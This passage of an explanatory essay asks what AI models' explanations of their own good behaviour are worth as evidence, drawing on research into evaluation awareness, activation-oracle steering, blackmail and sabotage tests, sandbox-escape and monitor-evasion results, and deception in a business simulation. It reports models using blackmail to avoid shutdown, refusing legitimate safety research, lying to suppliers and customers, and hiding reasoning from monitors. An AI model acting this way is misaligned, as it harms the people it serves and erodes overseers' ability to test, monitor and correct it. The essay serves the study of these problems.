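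The difference may be that the weights were a lasting tendency, which training could store as a fact about the model, while the injected "bread" was a single event. Adding 36 and 59 is also a single event, and nothing in these experiments shows that a model can report the steps of one computation. There is better evidence that models can report lasting tendencies, but the Llama model with a hidden goal shows that further training can suppress those reports.

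Researchers could test reports of single computations more directly by combining concept injection with circuit tracing. They could change the features a model uses to add two numbers, then ask how it got its answer. If the explanation changed to match the new computation, and nothing in the text revealed the change, the model would have some access to its method. If the model still described carrying a 1, its explanation would not depend on the computation.

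## What a model's explanation of its own cooperation is worth as evidence

A model that refuses a harmful request may say, when asked why, that it cares about the people who could get hurt. This is an after-the-fact explanation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59, but its accuracy may matter more. If the explanation is faithful, the model should also refuse when the request is worded differently or when nobody is checking. If the model instead refused because it suspected a test, it might comply with the same request when it doesn't suspect one.

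Anthropic looked for hidden causes of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 using features, activation oracles and interventions, rather than attribution graphs. The results show what the model represented, and sometimes what effect that had, but not the whole path to a reply.

### A blackmail test and an unspoken suspicion

One test comes from Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* research, which gave models a goal and no ethical way to reach it. The models consistently chose harm over failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI whose goal is to serve American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. One model reasoned that being shut down would stop it from serving those interests, so it should use the affair as leverage.

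Opus 4.6 almost never blackmails anyone in this test. It might refrain because blackmail is wrong, or because the situation looks staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or unspoken, that it is probably in a test. To look for the unspoken kind, Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each reply and had an activation oracle describe the model's internal activity at each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test. By this measure, evaluation awareness was very common and often appeared in transcripts where the model never mentioned a test.

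The measure probably overstates how many transcripts involve suspicion of testing, because one positive description out of 50 was enough to count a transcript. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing in 2% of its descriptions, and these errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would count even if none involved such suspicion. A change in the rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

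To produce such a change, the researchers recorded the model's vectors for a prompt describing an AI in a simulated test conversation and for one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference, v, roughly represents being in a test. They then subtracted some of it from the model's vectors, h, at every layer:

h′ = h − 0.1v

They scaled v to the average length of the model's middle-layer vectors and found that subtracting much more than a tenth of it made the replies degenerate. With this change, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. The oracle's descriptions mentioned them much less, but still fairly often.

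The blackmail rate stayed near zero, as did the rates of misbehavior in two related tests where the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. If the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, weakening that suspicion should have led to at least some blackmail. The result is only moderate evidence that the model held back for ethical reasons, because the suspicion didn't disappear.

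Training on similar scenarios is also an unlikely explanation. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained only two released Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built like these tests. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. It explained in the model's system card, quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised this even when it didn't say so.

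### What the suspicion did change

The same intervention had a clearer effect in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in many invented situations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to above the normal rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from helping users with misuse and from following harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less. Subtracting unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects, so the increase wasn't caused just by disturbing the model.

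Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests indicate. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Similarly, a shop assistant who refuses to sell beer to a boy of about 15 may suspect that he works for the licensing authority because he looks so young. To find out whether she cares about the law, we would need to know what she does when she is sure he is an ordinary customer.

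On either reading, an explanation that mentions only concern for people would be incomplete. Whether it is also unfaithful depends on whether the suspicion changed what the model did. If the model would have refused without the suspicion, a reader who trusted the explanation would still predict its behaviour correctly. But if it would have helped, the explanation omits the cause that decided the outcome.

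A model's silence about tests is also poor evidence that it has no suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version of Opus 4.6 with two older models, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
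| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but was best at identifying them when asked. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw the model mention tests often in Apollo's own scenarios. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

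Activation oracles also suggest that Opus 4.6 recognises particular experiments. In a well-known study from December 2024, researchers told an earlier Claude model that its developer had a partner called Jones Foods and that it should play down concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format that never mentioned the company. The model gave an ordinary answer, but the oracle's descriptions named Jones Foods and often mentioned December 2024. Training on text about a test may give a model information about which answers the researchers hope to see.

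### Refusing to help with safety research

Claude models sometimes refused legitimate requests from people working on AI safety, a separate problem covered in the last row of the table. In Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models to 14% for Opus 4.6.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to write software that would make test prompts look realistic, so that the model under test couldn't recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused, arguing that the task was deceptive, could be misused and would undermine safety evaluations. The worry about deception is plausible, but the objection about evaluations makes little sense because the software was meant to improve them.

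The model might have been giving a respectable excuse while protecting models' ability to spot tests. Anthropic's researchers had a similar concern that the second reason was a cover story. They found features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour active on the user's request, starting around the line about a model not knowing that it is in an evaluation. These features were active before the model began its reply, so they probably represented how the model interpreted the request. An activation oracle applied to the prompt also described a harmful request that called for refusal.

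The researchers found no features for concealment or false excuses while the model was giving its odd reason, apart from those already active on the prompt. That absence is weak evidence by itself, as is a step missing from a graph. The features active on the request are better evidence because they suggest an innocent cause for the refusal. But Anthropic reports no intervention on those features, so it hasn't shown that they caused the refusal.

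Anthropic also found that rewording the request was a fairly easy way to avoid these refusals. It suspects that the model was reacting to patterns common in attempts at misuse, such as users explaining at length why their purpose is legitimate. If so, the model's stated reason, "this would undermine safety evaluations", is a poor guide to when it refuses, because a reader who believed it would expect the model to refuse the reworded request too. The institute's results are consistent with this, since Opus 4.6 refused research tasks more often when the user said they were for safety than when the user gave a general research purpose.

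This explanation is more like the model's claim that it carried the 1 when adding than like a lie. The model probably represented the request as harmful, then produced the kind of argument that usually accompanies a refusal, whether or not that argument fit the request.

### Newer models and harder tests

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model in November, of which Fable has the stronger safeguards against misuse. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored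 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This measure is stricter than the one for Opus 4.6, because a passing thought about tests doesn't count. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because suspecting a test could make a model more careful, or lead it to take a fictional situation less seriously and behave worse. Anthropic had estimated the effect for Opus 4.6 by suppressing the awareness and counting what changed.

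Outside testing gives similar results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AISI on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't mean believing it, but when a model considers it almost every time, there are hardly any unsuspecting replies to compare with the rest. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

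One of those properties is that a model's written reasoning tends to include what it is doing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In an earlier test, Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, and its reasoning mentioned the task 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. The models were following instructions in both tests, so the results don't show how often they would hide something unprompted.

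In another test, a monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards for this test, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) also reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is present, which would be unexpected if they cooperated out of concern for people.

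A model may also represent more about its bad behaviour internally than it reports. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic found internal evidence that it represented these actions as out of bounds at the time. If it later claimed not to have recognised this, that explanation would be unfaithful.

### Why good motives are easy to state

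Models learn to explain kindness, as they learn to explain addition, from human writing. People who help others, or refuse to hurt them, often say they did so because they care. A model trained on their writing can give the same explanation whether its behaviour came from something like concern, a habit of refusing prompts that contain certain phrases, or a response to signs that it was being watched.

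Training affects the two kinds of explanation differently. Nobody rewarded Haiku for saying it had carried a 1, but developers do want models to express good values, and they select training examples accordingly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft advice for users with ethical problems, then rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and character the model should have. This kind of training makes a model more likely to express good values even if it doesn't hold them. Training can also replace a roughly faithful account of a motive with a pleasant false one, as the model with a hidden goal showed.

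A model's description of its values also depends on how the question is worded. After training models on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked some questions as "what does Claude think" and others as "what do you think". The answers differed, even though the models were supposed to be Claude. The gap persisted after the researchers added high-quality examples of the assistant expressing the intended values, and they also found it in Opus 4.5. They think this suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character. Whatever caused the gap, at least one set of answers must have described the model's values imperfectly.

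Good behaviour in training doesn't show why a model cooperates either, because models can learn from the same examples and go on to act for different reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still apply different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

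### Ignorance is not a hidden motive

These arguments show that a model might give a caring explanation without having caring motives, but not that its motives are bad. Like Haiku explaining its addition, a model that misdescribes why it refused may lack information about its own computation. The real cause of the refusal may be as harmless as a sensitivity to suspicious wording.

Unfaithful explanations aren't generally evidence of bad motives, since well-meaning people also misreport their reasons. If aligned and misaligned models are about equally likely to be wrong about their own workings, we learn little about whether a model is aligned by finding that its explanation is wrong.

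But a mechanism that involves no deception can still be unreliable. A model that refuses because of suspicious wording will refuse safety researchers who use that wording, and it may help a criminal who writes politely. Someone deciding where to deploy the model needs to know this.

Another reply is that models can't do some tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading it is a reasonable way to look for elaborate plots. This gives much less reason to trust a short explanation of a refusal. In the safety-research case, features for harmful requests were active before the model wrote anything, so it may not have needed the reasons it then gave.

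### Judging an explanation by its predictions

A model's explanation of its motive can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's circuits, as long as it predicts what the model does in new cases. "I refused because people could get hurt" predicts that the model will refuse a reworded version of the same request, help with a harmless request that sounds alarming, and behave the same when a monitor is removed. Researchers can test these predictions without asking the model to explain itself.

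Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name in the prompt. The model misbehaved fairly often when the prompt called it Claude, and significantly more often under other, randomly chosen names. Concern for patients should not depend on the name in the prompt. The researchers think the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped, so it behaved like the AIs in dramatic stories in its training data.

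Opus 4.6 also behaved badly in a business simulation run by Andon Labs, a testing company. The prompt told the model to do what it took to maximise profits, with its bank balance as the only measure of success. The model promised a customer a refund, then considered keeping the $3.50 because "every dollar counts". Andon Labs also reports that the model lied to suppliers and tried to fix prices with competitors. The explanation that the model is honest because it cares about people would have been a poor basis for predicting these actions. The model may have regarded the simulation as a game, and many people bluff in games, but that would be a limit on its honesty that the explanation leaves out.

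In the refund case, the model's written reasoning was more informative than anything the customer saw. In it, the model considered falsely claiming that the refund had gone through, rejected this as dishonest, and then considered not replying at all.

### Training on advice

The best argument for taking ethical explanations seriously is that training models to give them has changed the models' behavior. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce blackmail, sabotage and framing in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of tests for these behaviors. Their first training set, about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, lowered the rate only to 15%.

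The researchers then generated new responses in the same situations, using a temporary instruction that encouraged openness and respect for rules. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bad option. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the training data to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of conversations, totalling 3 million tokens, reduced the misbehaviour rate to about the same level. In these, a user had the ethical problem and Claude only gave advice, so the examples looked quite different from the tests and the model never practised resisting blackmail. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasons mattered a great deal.

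| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same situations, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, not rewritten | – | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice also carried over better to a separate, broader set of audits. Training on situations like the tests had improved test scores without a matching improvement in the audits. Such training is risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving much of the problem. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

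In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Across models trained on different mixtures of such documents, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less. This is the most direct evidence that a model's statements about its values can correlate with its behavior. But all of these models had learned the statements in a similar way, and the correlation might not hold for a model trained only to sound good.

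The results show that ethical explanations and ethical behaviour can share a cause in training, but not that any particular explanation is faithful. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the reasons the model gives the user, and they didn't trace how the model reached its decisions. Training could have changed the decisions and the explanations in parallel. It could also have taught the model to recognise moral tests, although Anthropic trained the underlying models before it published the blackmail scenario, so that scenario can't have been in their training data.

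Such training also doesn't always carry over to new situations. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice, which came from comparing many kinds of training, some of which generalised much better than others. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would cause serious harm. A good explanation is therefore most informative about situations similar to those in which researchers have already compared the model's words with its actions.

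### Putting numbers on an explanation

Bayes' rule shows how much a model's explanation should change our estimate of whether it is aligned, meaning that it would keep cooperating even if it were sure that nobody could check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 out of 1,000 models are aligned and 200 are misaligned, so a randomly chosen model has an 80% chance of being aligned. When asked why they cooperated, 98% of the aligned models say that they care about people. So do 90% of the misaligned models, because training has rewarded that answer in them too.

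The explanation then comes from 784 aligned models and 180 misaligned ones. For a model that gives it, the chance of being aligned is

784 / (784 + 180) ≈ 81%

The explanation raises the estimate by little more than one percentage point. Its strength as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which aligned and misaligned models give it, which is 98/90, or about 1.09. If training made misaligned models give the explanation as reliably as aligned ones, the ratio would be 1, and the explanation, however sincere it sounded, would not be evidence of alignment.

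Asking again adds little evidence, because the same training produces every answer, and a misaligned model that gives the explanation once will probably give it every time. Someone who treated ten such answers as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.09 ten times and end up overconfident, at about 90%.

A model's failure to give the explanation is more informative. Only 16 aligned models and 20 misaligned ones fail to give it, so the chance that such a model is aligned falls to 44%. Reading what models say about their motives is therefore worthwhile for the rare alarming answer, even though the usual answer proves little.

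The same calculation works for other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Rate among aligned models | Rate among misaligned models | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it cares about people | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Doesn't say so | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Behaves well in a test it can't recognise | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Behaves well in a test it usually recognises | 95% | 90% | 81% |
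| Circuit tracing finds nothing wrong | 100% | 75% | 84% |

The two test results differ because of evaluation awareness. Suppose a misaligned model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, it passes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of them. Passing a test would otherwise have been good evidence, but it becomes about as weak as the model's own explanation. The 43% and 96% figures for Mythos 5.2 therefore matter even if the model's suspicions have never caused it to misbehave.

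The example assumes that researchers using circuit tracing would catch a quarter of misaligned models and never wrongly flag an aligned one. All 800 aligned models and 150 misaligned ones would then have clean results, so a model with a clean result would have about an 84% chance of being aligned (800/950). This raises the probability more than the explanation does, but still only slightly. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, even a model with both the right explanation and a clean trace would have only about an 85% chance of being aligned.

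The assumption of no false alarms is generous, because features for deception or rule-breaking can also be active in a model that is behaving well. If researchers wrongly flagged 5% of aligned models, they would flag 40 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones, so a flag would be a reason to investigate but far from proof of misalignment.

### What a clean trace would prove

Lindsey and colleagues offer their circuit-tracing cases only as existence proofs, and Anthropic's summary of their work warns that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A trace that finds no bad motive could therefore have missed one.

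The researchers found graphs useful on a quarter of prompts, but that isn't a detection rate either, because a graph can explain well how a model chose a word without showing why the model was being helpful. Researchers may also not choose to trace the prompts on which a misaligned model would act differently, and if a motive had no effect on a reply, even a perfect graph of that reply would not show it. The 25% in the example could therefore be far too high.

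Researchers would have to catch about 79% of misaligned models, with no false alarms, for a clean result to raise the estimated probability that a model is aligned from 80% to 95%. To raise it from 80% to 99%, they would have to catch about 96%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for motives that arose in ordinary training, because that would require models whose real motives researchers already knew.

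Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, and it doesn't base this argument on the models' explanations either. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models actually received, and the company's alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which would weaken the assessment in the same way as it weakened the test in the example.
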